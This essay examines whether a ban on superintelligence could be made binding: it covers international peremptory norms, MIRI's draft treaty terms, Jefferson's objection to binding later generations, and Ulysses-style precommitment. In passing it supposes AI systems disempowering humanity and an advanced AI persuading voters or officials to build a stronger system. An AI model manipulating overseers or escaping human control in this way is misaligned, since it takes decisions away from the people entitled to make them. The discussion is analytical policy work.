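A treaty binds only the states that join it. A peremptory norm (*jus cogens*) binds every state, including one that objected from the start. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines it as a norm that the international community of states as a whole accepts as one from which no state may depart and which only a later norm of the same character can modify.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, explains how to recognize a peremptory norm in its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022). The rule must already belong to general international law, usually as custom, which means that states generally follow it because they regard it as law. A treaty provision can also serve as its basis. States must separately accept that nobody may opt out of the rule, though acceptance by "a very large and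 representative majority" of states is enough. Lawyers can look for evidence of this acceptance in official statements, constitutions, court decisions and votes at international conferences. The views of campaigners and scientists may provide context, but they don't count as acceptance by states.

Under Article 53, a treaty that conflicts with an existing peremptory norm is void from the beginning. Under Article 64, a new peremptory norm ends any older treaty that conflicts with it. For example, a treaty between two states to return each other's escaped slaves would have ended when the prohibition of slavery became peremptory.

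The prohibition of slavery is one of eight norms on the Commission's list, which the Commission does not claim is complete. The others are the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid, the basic rules of humanitarian law, and the right of self-determination. Under international law, no treaty can now permit slavery, which the Corwin Amendment was meant to protect permanently.

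Governments have been cautious about the Commission's work. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly put off considering the conclusions, and a draft resolution the UN circulated the following year only took note of them and of the range of comments governments had made.

A later norm of the same rank can replace even a peremptory norm, but it is hard to see how this would happen lawfully. States normally change the law by making treaties or by starting a new practice, but a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and the Commission concludes that a conflicting custom does not come into existence. The first states to act on a new view would presumably be breaking the law until nearly everyone agreed with them. To replace the norm, later generations would need something close to a worldwide change of mind, and there is no procedure for recording one.

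### Could a ban on superintelligence become one?

A ban on superintelligence would not meet the conditions today. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but states that refrain because they don't know how to build one are not following a rule. The American government opposes binding limits, which counts against the claim that states as a whole accept a ban.

A treaty could change this if almost every country joined it and treated the ban as binding even on countries that hadn't joined. But the precedents are discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, but the Commission's list still doesn't include a ban on chemical weapons as such. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found no comprehensive and universal prohibition of nuclear weapons in international law. The eight listed norms mostly forbid ways of treating people or other states, and none forbids a technology.

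Supporters might do better to argue from an existing norm. A superintelligence that disempowered humanity would end the self-determination of every people on Earth, so a state that knowingly built one would arguably violate a peremptory norm. This argument covers only systems likely to disempower humanity, not those that people have good reason to think they could control, so it does not support a ban based on ability alone.

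Ordinary customary law is a more realistic goal. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty does not release a state from a duty it also has under general international law. If a ban became customary law, it would still bind a state that left the treaty. But states that later decided to build superintelligence together could agree among themselves to set the custom aside, at least if they did not infringe the rights of others.

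Later governments could not override a peremptory norm against superintelligence by treaty. If researchers solved the safety problem in 2070 and every major government wanted to go ahead, a treaty to build superintelligence would still be void until a new norm of equal rank replaced the old one. A peremptory norm would therefore not suit anyone who wants to ban superintelligence only until it is safe, unless the norm itself included that condition.

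### Leaving the MIRI agreement

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence rather than ban it permanently. As with the three weapons treaties in the table, any state may decide on its own to leave, but the terms are much harsher. Article XV of the November 2025 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out these terms.

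As is conventional, the agreement has unlimited duration but lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that wanted to leave because superintelligence had become safe would have to describe a missed opportunity as a threat to its supreme interests, but nobody could overrule it, because each state judges this for itself.

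Unusually, during the 12 months the departing state must help the other parties make sure that it cannot develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to a place that the agreement's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The rule for chips covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. A country would therefore lose the machines that ran its everyday AI services as well as those it might use to train a superintelligence.

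A country that has left the treaty remains subject to what Article XII calls Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. Other states would normally start with measures such as sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centers. The Executive Council would review each action, but a state could act first and explain itself afterwards.

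Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surrender of hardware goes beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. They cite North Korea as a precedent for continued liability, because the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on it in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council decided on those measures, whereas under Article XII a single state could act on its own evidence.

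It is doubtful that this is still a right to withdraw. A country that leaves a treaty is normally free to do what the treaty forbade. A country that leaves under Article XV can stop paying its share and policing its own researchers for the coalition, but the ban still applies to it by force, even though escaping the ban would most likely have been its reason for leaving.

When Finland leaves the landmine convention, the mines go on Finnish soil. A country that leaves a superintelligence treaty to build superintelligence puts everybody at risk, and it is hard to see why its change of mind should settle the matter for the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues also fear that one departure would set off a race. This reasoning justifies stopping the country from building superintelligence, but it does not obviously justify taking all its larger computing clusters, particularly if other countries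 could check that it used them only for existing systems.

The terms would also affect countries unequally. A small state would have to comply, but if the United States or China gave notice of withdrawal, the other parties would have to take the hardware from an uncooperative nuclear power. Scher and colleagues suggest ways to guard against this, such as kill switches that would let each of the two countries permanently shut down the other's chips. These would make the treaty much stronger, but they would also let one government destroy a large part of the other's economy in an unrelated dispute.

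Article XII could make the whole agreement void. The prohibition of aggression is a peremptory norm, and a treaty that conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it is void as a whole, so a court could not strike out one article and keep the rest. The draft appeals to the right of self-defense in the United Nations Charter, and its parties would agree not to regard Protective Actions as aggression. But states cannot make aggression lawful by agreeing to call it something else. The treaty's validity would therefore depend largely on whether bombing a data center, perhaps years before anyone finished a superintelligence, is self-defense. International lawyers disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first, and many would reject a strike made so early.

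### Who could change it

Since leaving the treaty has such serious consequences, a later government that disliked the ban would have to seek an amendment. Two versions of the draft have almost identical withdrawal terms but very different amendment procedures.

The more demanding version is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. Any party may propose an amendment, a third of the parties must agree to consider it, and every party must accept it before it takes effect. If a 15-member Executive Council recommends the amendment, it is accepted unless any party objects within 90 days. With nearly 200 parties, an amendment to lift the ban would probably fail, however safe superintelligence had become.

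Under Article XIV of the November 2025 version, an amendment takes effect as soon as all members of the Executive Council agree. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* says it may never have others. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. The Council must invite every party to a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change the text.

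Because the United States and China could amend MIRI's agreement by themselves, the ban would be far easier to lift, which matters if it is meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. But that protection is weak when only two governments have to agree, because two leaders who both wanted superintelligence could quickly remove the ban for the whole world. They could also tighten it for everyone. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment by default binds only the states that accept it, but a country that joined MIRI's agreement would be consenting in advance to whatever the United States and China later decided.

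In both versions, technical staff could revise the limits on computing power and the categories of forbidden research without a treaty amendment. The Council could veto these changes in the November version and would have to approve them by majority vote in the other. This flexibility is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it also lets officials make the ban much stricter or looser without a vote in any national parliament.

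A Brazilian parliament elected in 2080 would have very little say under either version. Under the draft on the book's website, Brazil could stop the ban from being lifted but could not lift it itself. Under the November version, it could do neither unless it had won a seat on the Council.

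## The objection that each generation has a right to govern itself

Someone who comes of age in 2080 under a treaty against superintelligence could reasonably ask what right people in the 2020s had to decide this for her. She will never have voted for their governments, and most of those people will be dead. Thomas Jefferson raised this objection against all lasting laws in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, dates the debate about constitutions and justice between generations from that letter.

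### Jefferson's argument

Jefferson wrote *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* while he was the American minister in Paris, where the French Revolution had begun that summer. In it he asked whether one generation may bind another, and argued in five steps that it may not.

1. The earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and keep what it produces without owning it outright. The dead have no rights over the earth.
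2. Nobody has a natural right to burden land after his own death. Heirs do often pay a dead man's debts, but only because the law of their society requires it. If a landowner could pledge the harvests of the next hundred years, the land would belong to the dead.
3. A society has no more rights than its members have together, so a whole generation cannot burden the land after its death either.
4. An heir lives under a society that can order him to pay. Nobody has that authority over two successive generations, so they stand to each other as independent nations do.
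5. A generation therefore cannot pass on a debt that it could not repay in its own time. Government deals only with persons and property, and the living are masters of both, so laws and constitutions expire in the same way as debts.

Jefferson argued in his letter that anyone who enforces a law beyond its natural term is using force without right. He believed nobody had asked before whether one generation may bind another, but Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, finds that much of the letter was commonplace and that its opening premise was already a cliché.

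The third step is doubtful, because a state may tax and imprison people even though no single citizen has a natural right to do so. The fourth step matters most for a ban, because if generations were like separate nations, a ban that Americans passed in 2027 would have no more authority over Americans in 2080 than over the French.

### The nineteen-year term

To work out how long a law may last, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. But real people are born and die every day, so he concluded that a law may last only until half of the adults alive when it passed have died.

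Jefferson took his figures from the French naturalist Buffon, who had recorded the ages at which 23,994 people died. He imagined a society with that many births every year and the same pattern of deaths. It would always have 348,417 people over 21, and half of those alive at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19.

The same method gives a longer term today. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera 2026) applies the American death rates of 2024 to an imaginary 100,000 births. If 100,000 people were born every year and the rates never changed, there would always be 5,812,874 people aged 21 or over. The term ends when half of them have died, leaving 2,906,437. After *t* years the survivors are aged 21 + *t* or over, so to find *t* we need the age above which 2,906,437 people are alive. There are 2,907,925 people above the age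 of 51, which is 1,488 too many, and 93,201 between 51 and 52. The age is therefore 51 + 1,488/93,201, or 51.02, and subtracting 21 gives a term of 30.0 years.

| | Jefferson's calculation | United States, 2024 death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Births each year | 23,994 | 100,000 |
| People aged 21 and over | 348,417 | 5,812,874 |
| Half of them | about 174,200 | 2,906,437 |
| Time until half have died | 18 years 8 months | 30 years |

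Counting from 18, the current voting age, gives about 31.4 years. As a check, the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 death rates, gives about 29.8 years from age 21 if equal numbers of boys and girls are born. The American population has grown, so its adults are somewhat younger than this method assumes, and the true term is probably a little longer.

Under Jefferson's rule, an American ban passed in 2027 would expire in about 2057 and would need nine renewals to last three centuries.

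### Is a power of repeal enough?

One reply is that successors can repeal a law they dislike, but Jefferson denied that this leaves them as free as an expiry date would. He argued that representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and every bill has to get past various checks. He had a point, and in 2057 most Americans might want to lift the Sanders–Casar ban and still fail to get a repeal past a hostile president or a determined minority in the Senate. But a repeal of the law against fraud could be blocked in the same way. Jefferson wanted every law to expire, including that one, but few people today would agree that a fraudster may ignore any statute more than thirty years old.

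Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer, shared Jefferson's principle but did not think laws should expire on a fixed date. In *Rights of Man* (1791) he attacked the English Parliament of 1689 for submitting to William and Mary on behalf of its posterity "for ever". He called the presumption of governing beyond the grave the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. He accepted old laws because he thought they draw their force from the living, who could repeal them and choose not to.

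Article 28 of the French Declaration of Rights of 1793 similarly declares that a people always has the right to change its constitution, and that one generation may not subject future ones to its laws. Together, the two clauses seem to require a power to change laws rather than an expiry date for them. The constitution that accompanied the declaration never took effect, and France replaced it in 1795.

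### Madison's reply

Madison received the letter early in 1790 and replied that February. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he called the idea a great one but doubted it was compatible with human affairs. He had three main objections, and each bears on a ban.

James Madison pointed out that some acts of the dead benefit the unborn. A country may borrow to repel an invasion whose evils would have lasted for many generations, and he thought the existing American debt might be of this kind. It is fair to ask successors who benefit to share the cost, as long as they owe no more than they received. A ban that prevented a catastrophe would easily pass this test at first. But suppose researchers learn in 2070 how to build superintelligence safely. People born after that would get little from the ban and would still give up whatever a safe system could do for them. Unlike a war debt, which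 taxpayers can pay off, a permanent ban would keep burdening each new generation, however little that generation gained from it.

Madison also thought it dangerous for laws and governments to keep expiring. A government with an end date might lapse before anyone had agreed on the next one. If property laws expired, people would fight over whether to revive them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. A ban on superintelligence that expired would be at least as vulnerable. Companies would buy chips and hire researchers in the years before the deadline, and a gap of a few months between bans might be long enough to train a system that nobody could recall.

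Expiry would also give the ban's opponents the blocking power that its supporters have under an ordinary statute. If an American ban needed renewal, a president and 34 senators could let it lapse even if most of Congress wanted to keep it. Madison also saw that the obstacles to repealing a law make it hard to renew one. This is a good argument against automatic expiry, but not a reason to forbid repeal.

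His third objection was that we may infer people's assent to an established law when nobody positively dissents from it. He doubted that civil society could do without this inference. Majority rule rests on everyone's agreement to it, so without tacit assent, each person who came of age would have to expressly accept majority rule, or the whole society would have to re-enact every law unanimously.

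But silence is evidence of acceptance only if voters could have lifted the ban. If they were free to lift it and left it in place for forty years, that is some evidence that they accept it. Even then the evidence may be weak, because a ban on precursor systems could keep people from learning what they were missing.

Although Madison had objections to Jefferson's principle, he wanted legislators to keep it in mind to restrain the living generation from imposing "unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors".

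### Modern versions of the objection

The philosopher Michael Otsuka, who grounds political authority in consent, restated the problem in 2003 without Jefferson's theory of property. As Tremmel quotes him, he asks how the laws of a deceased generation can have "any authority over the present generation" of the same country. Even if a ban on superintelligence is a good idea, that doesn't give it such authority, just as a stranger's excellent advice about my diet doesn't put me under any obligation to him.

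Víctor Muñiz-Fraticelli, a political philosopher at McGill University, describes the complaint of people born under a perpetual constitution in a 2009 chapter quoted in Futility Closet's *Sunrise, Sunset* (2016). The founders discussed, negotiated and approved the text, but those born later must accept it without having consented or taken part. He still thinks constitutions overwhelmingly benefit future generations. According to Tremmel, he also argues that a crowd of individuals becomes a sovereign people only through a norm that gives it authority, so the people cannot be the source of that norm.

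This argument, like the defense of clauses that protect the amendment process, covers inherited rules about voting and parliaments. It extends to a ban on superintelligence only if self-government could not survive superintelligence.

Tremmel criticizes Muñiz-Fraticelli for calling every constitution without an expiry date perpetual. Tremmel reserves the word for a constitution that nobody may amend, repeal or replace. Most constitutions endure by default, lasting until opposition reaches a certain level. An irrevocable ban on superintelligence differs in the same way from a revisable ban with no end date. Both could still be in force in 2150, but the people alive then would be permitted to lift only the revisable one.

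Tremmel calls a generation sovereign if it has a realistic chance to live under constitutional provisions of its own choosing, so a purely formal power to change the law is not enough. Some defenders of rigid constitutions reply that successors can always revolt. Tremmel considers this the most cynical argument, because revolutions often lead to civil war and great loss of life. He gives the example of Iran, where some of the constitution's religious provisions are unalterable and the authorities brutally suppressed mass protests from 2009 onward. Telling people under an irrevocable ban that they could overthrow their government would be a similarly poor answer.

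Ludvig Beckman, a Swedish political theorist, has examined whether the living can dominate people who do not yet exist, for example through constitutions. In republican political thought, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if he never does, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated.

Dead legislators cannot give new orders, so any domination would come mainly from the living people who enforce their ban. If later voters could not overrule these judges or officials, the enforcers would have something close to a master's power over them, including the power to decide which research counted as forbidden. If voters can change or lift the ban, they can control its enforcers, and the charge of domination largely fails.

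Other writers see a need to bind governments for the sake of later generations. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, describes "constraining devices", rules that are fair between generations and that elected officials cannot abandon without consequences. He has defended putting such rules in constitutions. Politicians facing an election tend to neglect harms that come after it. A rule that is hard to amend may therefore restrain them more than it restrains citizens, provided that the citizens adopted it after long and inclusive debate and can change it the same way.

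This defense suits an entrenched ban on superintelligence fairly well, because the profits from building it could arrive before an election and the harm afterwards. But it gives little support to a ban that could never be amended, which would restrain citizens as tightly as politicians. The defense is incomplete even for an amendable ban, since people born later took no part in the debate that was supposed to justify it.

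### Can a people govern itself only across time?

Jefferson assumed that self-government means rule by the will of the living. The American legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld rejects this in *Freedom and Time* (2001). He argues that a people governs itself only across time, by making commitments and living up to them. A person who did only what he wanted at each moment could hardly raise a child or finish a long book, and we would not think him especially free. On this view, Americans who kept a fifty-year-old ban in 2077 would be keeping their own commitment, because they would belong to the same people as the voters of 2027.

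Rubenfeld is right that a nation can do little of value if it reconsiders everything every morning. His argument also explains why a ban could deserve some respect from people who would not have voted for it. But one can usually reconsider a commitment for good reasons. A couple who stay married only because the law forbids divorce may not be keeping a promise in the way that a couple free to divorce are. An irrevocable ban would leave later Americans no choice about whether to keep the commitment, so it is hard to see how keeping it would be an exercise of self-government. The argument also covers only a people's commitments to itself, so it does not show that Brazilians must keep a commitment made mainly by Americans and Chinese.

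### Overlapping generations

Generations overlap, so one never hands the country over to the next on a single day. At 2024 death rates, and in the same unchanging population, about one adult in six would be new to the electorate ten years after a ban passed, half after thirty years, and more than nine in ten after sixty. New voters would always join an electorate that was already living with the ban and could debate it with them.

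This undermines Jefferson's comparison with independent nations, since two nations do not share a parliament or raise each other's children. It also makes his thirty-year term look arbitrary, because a law does not suddenly lose its authority when the share of its original voters still alive falls from 51 percent to 49.

The overlap between generations is a good reply to the objection if the ban can be revised, because each year's electorate can keep it or lift it. But overlap strengthens the objection to an irrevocable ban. Someone who turned 18 the year after it passed would never have a say in it, and older voters would have no further say, even if they had changed their minds. Tremmel likewise finds that very rigid constitutions are a problem between young and old people alive today, as well as between the living and the unborn.

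### Irreversible facts

Every generation also leaves its successors with things they cannot undo. Our ancestors decided where the cities would stand and drove some species to extinction, and we will leave radioactive waste. We may resent some of what we inherited, but we don't usually say that the dead are governing us. A supporter of an irrevocable ban could ask why the ban would count as governing later generations if these things do not.

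One difference between a ban and the extinction of a bird is that a ban requires obedience. The extinction limits what we can do, but nobody goes to prison for trying to bring the bird back, whereas some violations of the Sanders–Casar bill could carry up to 20 years in prison. Jefferson and Otsuka deny that the dead have the authority to require obedience, but they can still accept that the dead have changed the world.

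This answer would let a government escape the objection by dismantling the chip factories and destroying the research instead of passing a law, then claiming that it had only changed the facts. Like the gravel in Posner and Vermeule's park, the missing factories would obstruct a later majority much as a law does. Past generations constrained us mostly incidentally, by building cities for their own use. A generation that destroys knowledge so that its grandchildren cannot make a certain choice is trying to make that choice for them. The right to self-government should therefore also count against deliberate, permanent physical changes, at least when their purpose is to prevent later people from changing their minds.

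### Building superintelligence would also bind successors

Jefferson illustrated his argument with a hypothetical loan. In his example, Louis XV's generation borrows from Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years and spends all the money on eating and drinking, on condition that its successors pay more than 12 percent a year forever. Jefferson thought that the successors would owe nothing. A generation that built a dangerous superintelligence for its own profit would treat its successors in much the same way, except that they could not reject this burden, because if they lost control of the superintelligence, they could not regain it by voting.

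The objection does not justify leaving superintelligence unregulated out of respect for later generations, because doing nothing might take the decision away from them more completely than a ban would. Judging which is easier to reverse requires evidence about both, but a revisable ban is at least meant to leave the decision open.

The case for an irrevocable ban needs the further claim that some later generation would lift a revisable one too soon. If every generation has an equal right to govern itself, the generation of 2060 may not use that right to lift the ban when doing so could end self-government for the generation of 2090. This is a serious reason to limit repeal, but only while superintelligence threatens self-government. If people learn to build it safely, that reason no longer applies, and the ban would be blocking repeal just when they had the best reason for it.

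### Which bans the objection defeats

The objection defeats an irrevocable ban that outlives the people who made it. A short period during which the ban cannot be repealed is much easier to defend. Tremmel notes that Kuwait's constitution barred amendments for its first five years, and that Qatar's has a similar ten-year bar. A ten-year lock on a superintelligence ban would bind mostly the people who had chosen it, and even Jefferson's rule would allow a lock of about thirty years. New voters would still have grounds to object, but they would know when they could repeal the ban.

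An indefinite ban withstands this objection if successors can revise it. They would inherit it as they inherit the criminal law and could change it by the same means. A conditional ban also withstands the objection, provided that later people can meet its condition and replace whoever certifies that it is met.

Entrenched bans are harder to judge. A rule that only delays repeal still leaves the decision to the living majority, but under the American amendment procedure, thirteen small states could keep a ban that nearly everyone else wanted to lift. After about 2057, most of the people they blocked would never have had a say in the ban. That would be a real loss of self-government, and only a grave and continuing danger could justify it.

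A Brazilian voter in 2080 might be worse off under a treaty banning superintelligence than an American under an ordinary statute, even if the treaty were formally easy to amend. If only the United States and China could amend it, as in MIRI's November 2025 draft, her complaint would be mainly about those two governments in her own time, and a right against earlier generations would do little to help her.

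## Precommitment and the comparison with Ulysses

Jefferson's rule bars a generation from binding its successors but not from binding itself. Supporters of a ban can therefore present it as self-restraint. They can argue that we expect to be tempted to build superintelligence, so we should make it difficult for ourselves while we still can. Philosophers call this precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices to avoid a foreseen mistake.

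The standard example of precommitment comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, but the enchantress Circe has warned him that their song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. When he hears the song, he begs to be released, but the crew row on and untie him only once the ship is out of earshot.

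The ropes take away a choice, yet most people would say that Ulysses is still in charge of his life. Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* that the ropes let his lasting, rational self overrule a momentary, irrational one, which increases his capacity to run his own life. He does give the crew power that they could abuse, but his instructions are exact, so they have nothing to decide for him.

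### When a precommitment is binding

Pelc (2026) asks in *Ulysses Unbound* how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who told them to keep him tied or the one who later orders them to release him. A captain's later order normally replaces his earlier one, just as a later statute replaces an earlier one. Four conditions justify the crew in making an exception here and following the earlier order.

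Ulysses knew that the song would take away his judgment, and he begged to be released, as he had predicted. If he had instead shouted that the ship was on fire, the crew would have had good reason to listen. He also had a clearer head when he ordered the crew to tie him up than when he begged. If he had been drunk when he gave that order and sober when he asked to be released, the crew should have obeyed the later order.

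Ulysses ordered his own restraint. If he had tied up a passenger who wanted to swim ashore, he might have saved her life, but he would have needed a justification other than his own consent. Everyone also knew when he would be released. Keeping him tied up for the rest of his life would have protected him from the sirens no better than keeping him tied up until the ship had passed them.

Spinoza wrote that Ulysses showed good sense by thanking his comrades afterwards for keeping him bound, a passage that Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes at the start of its essay on constitutions. Such thanks are evidence that a restraint was justified, but only if the person giving them is free to judge. Elster warned in an earlier book that almost any upbringing could produce children who approve of it. People raised under a ban on superintelligence might likewise be grateful for it because they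 had never been able to examine the alternative.

### Psychiatric Ulysses contracts

Psychiatry has a legal instrument based on the story. In a Ulysses contract, also called a self-binding directive, a person asks doctors to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she objects at the time. It is meant mainly for people with conditions that come and go, such as bipolar disorder. During a manic episode, someone may feel better than ever, spend her savings, and refuse the treatment she would have wanted a month earlier.

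Patients often support self-binding directives. *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (Gergel et al., 2021) analyzed answers from 565 people in Britain who reported having the condition. Of these, 463 supported the directives, and 411 of the supporters said their main reason was that illness distorted their thinking. Most were describing something that had already happened to them, so they had much better evidence of a coming impairment than Circe's warning gave Ulysses.

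Washington State law shows how such a contract can work. A person must have the capacity to make decisions when she signs the directive, normally in front of two witnesses. She chooses whether she can revoke it while incapacitated. If she gives up that power and later refuses to enter hospital, the hospital can admit her under the directive only if two professionals agree that she lacks capacity and staff find that no less restrictive setting would do. The hospital must release her within 14 days unless she agrees to stay or ordinary involuntary detention law applies.

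The patient can revoke the directive whenever she has capacity, and she doesn't have to give a good reason. It therefore binds her when she is ill, but not if she changes her mind while well. Doctors may still mistake a change of mind for a symptom, and some people in the British survey rejected directives because they thought their judgment could be valid even when they were ill. This is why the law requires someone to examine the patient at the time, instead of relying on her earlier prediction that she would be ill.

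### From the mast to the constitution

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made the story famous in political theory with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In his account, people bind themselves when they carry out one decision now to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. He was mostly interested in individuals, such as smokers who want to quit, but he also suggested that an electorate might use periodic elections or an independent central bank to protect itself from its own impulses. Still, he denied that a generation has any legitimate right to bind its successors.

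The American legal scholar Stephen Holmes defended constitutions on different grounds. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people's lives today. He answered that people cannot decide anything together until they have a procedure for deciding, and cannot settle anything if that procedure is always open to challenge. He compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which make it possible to say things. St. John, reviewing Holmes's later book *Passions and Constraint*, describes his view that a democracy must restrict its own decision-making to function properly.

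This argument doesn't assume that anyone will become irrational, so it is easier to apply to a whole society than the story of the sirens. It supports entrenching the procedure later people would use to decide about superintelligence: who votes, how long they must wait, and what evidence they must hear first. A ban goes further because it makes that decision for them, so the argument supports a ban only if superintelligence would itself destroy democracy.

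### Why Elster changed his mind

Elster later withdrew much of the analogy, and in *Ulises revisitado* he describes the article as partly an exercise in self-criticism. He quotes his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too extreme but probably closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

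His first example is from the French Revolution. In 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops near the assembly that was writing a constitution. The assembly remembered this, and its constitution of 1791 barred the king from stationing soldiers within about 59 kilometers of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in that decision, so he had not bound himself.

Elster also imagines a constitutional assembly in which 51 percent of the members favor strong property rights but expect to lose their majority soon. They write those rights into the constitution and require a 67 percent vote to remove them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence might likewise hurry to entrench it while they had a majority, if they feared that useful AI products would soon win over the public. Unlike Ulysses, who was guarding against his own future behavior, they would be guarding against their opponents.

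*Ulysses Unbound* develops two objections. The first is that constitutions often bind people other than their framers, including later majorities. The part of a person that plans for the long term may fairly claim to speak for the whole person, but no group has an inherent claim to speak for a whole society. As Elster puts it, society has "neither an ego nor an id". The second objection is that a constitution may not bind anybody, because nobody outside a society can hold it to its commitments as the crew held Ulysses. International institutions with enforcement powers are a partial exception, but even they can usually only penalize a society for breaking a commitment.

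Elster accepted some cases of political self-binding. He counts the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which created a powerful court that could strike down parliament's own laws, as a clear example. A treaty on superintelligence could meet his objection about the missing crew, since each country would have the others to hold it to its word, but it would still have to answer his objection about binding other people.

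### Weakness or disagreement?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that people who use the Ulysses analogy mistake disagreement for weakness of will. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that citizens disagree in good faith about rights and justice, and still disagree after calm discussion. When a later majority rejects an earlier decision, the balance of opinion has changed, and we have no general reason to treat the earlier view as the community's true opinion and the later one as a lapse.

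This objection is a serious problem for a long ban on superintelligence, because informed people already disagree about whether superintelligence could be made safe. Bengio thinks research might make it safe, and Fry thinks nothing could. If Bengio's side wins a majority in 2060 after decades of research, nobody could call that a fit of madness just because Fry's side had won in 2027.

Kis sets out two further points from Waldron. The first is that panics and temptations are usually brief, so a delay could deal with them and leave the majority free to act afterwards. A rule like Denmark's, which puts an election between two votes on an amendment, would give them time to pass. The second is that Ulysses's crew followed exact instructions, whereas judges must interpret abstract principles. Waldron compares judges to a friend who takes a drinker's car keys and must then use her own judgment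 about when to return them. The head of the department in the Sanders–Casar bill would be in the friend's position, because he or she would adjust the computing threshold for the pause every year.

Kis accepts both differences between Ulysses and a society but thinks a society can still precommit itself. He points out that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. Voters disagree with their representatives and can't give them binding instructions either. Kis therefore drops the contrast between a sane self and a mad one and compares procedures instead. He argues that fully rational people can have reason to commit themselves to whichever procedure is more likely to reach correct decisions.

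Kis illustrates this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Suppose that 101 people vote independently on a question with one right answer. If each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If each has a 45 percent chance, that falls to about 16 percent. With more voters, these figures move closer to 100 and 0 percent. Kis argues that a single voter among millions has little reason to study a complicated issue, because her vote will almost never decide it, and that poorly informed voters may all err in the same direction. Members of a parliament have more reason to study the issue, and staff to help them.

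His reply suggests that a well-informed assembly might judge whether to lift a ban better than a snap referendum would. But he defends committing to a procedure, which excludes bad decisions without specifying them in advance. An irrevocable ban instead forbids one particular decision, even if the best available procedure would have produced it.

Waldron also argues that a rule isn't democratic just because a democracy adopted it, since a people could vote to abolish voting. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) defends theories of precommitment against this criticism and proposes conditions that constitutional rights must meet to count as democratic. The Canadian philosopher Wil Waluchow answered Waldron in *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005) by arguing that judges develop the meaning of a charter of rights over time, much as they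 develop the common law. If so, the founders settle less than Waldron supposes. Waluchow's reply helps a ban only to the extent that the ban's meaning can change, and it leaves judges to decide how much it can change, as in Honduras.

### Would anyone be impaired?

Competitive pressure is the impairment that supporters of a ban are most likely to foresee. A government that wants to be cautious today may build superintelligence tomorrow because it fears that a rival will build it first. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that this pressure has already begun.

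But a race can go badly even if everybody thinks clearly. Suppose two governments would both rather see nobody build superintelligence than race each other to it, but each fears above all that the other will build it first. If neither can trust the other to hold back, both may race. Their problem is a lack of trust rather than weak will. A mutual ban can solve it if each can check that the other complies, but a government that bound only itself would be vulnerable to its rival.

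*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. People precommit strategically when they restrict themselves to influence what others do. A treaty during a race would be strategic. Ulysses's ropes were not, since the sirens would have sung whether or not he was tied up. The reason for the treaty depends on the rivalry and weakens if the rivalry ends.

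The comparison with Ulysses fits the temptation of profit less well. An executive who stands to earn billions, or a politician who depends on the industry's donations, may sincerely underestimate the danger. They would resemble Ulysses if they asked for a rule to protect them from their own greed. But usually the public would be restraining companies that had not asked for it, which is ordinary regulation and can be justified by the harm the companies might do to others.

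Persuasion by AI systems is the closest parallel to the sirens' song. An advanced system might convince voters or officials that it was safe to build a more powerful one. The technology the ban was meant to control would then have distorted the decision to lift it. A person who expected to be persuaded in this way could reasonably ask others to ignore what she said afterwards.

Manipulation is hard to tell from a good argument. If supporters of the ban treated every later change of opinion as a sign of manipulation, no evidence could count against them. Two professionals can examine a patient and certify that he has lost the capacity to decide, but nobody can do this for an electorate of 200 million, and few of us would trust an official who claimed to. It would be safer to regulate how people decide whether to lift the ban, for example by requiring a long delay and independent human checks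 of any safety claim an AI system makes.

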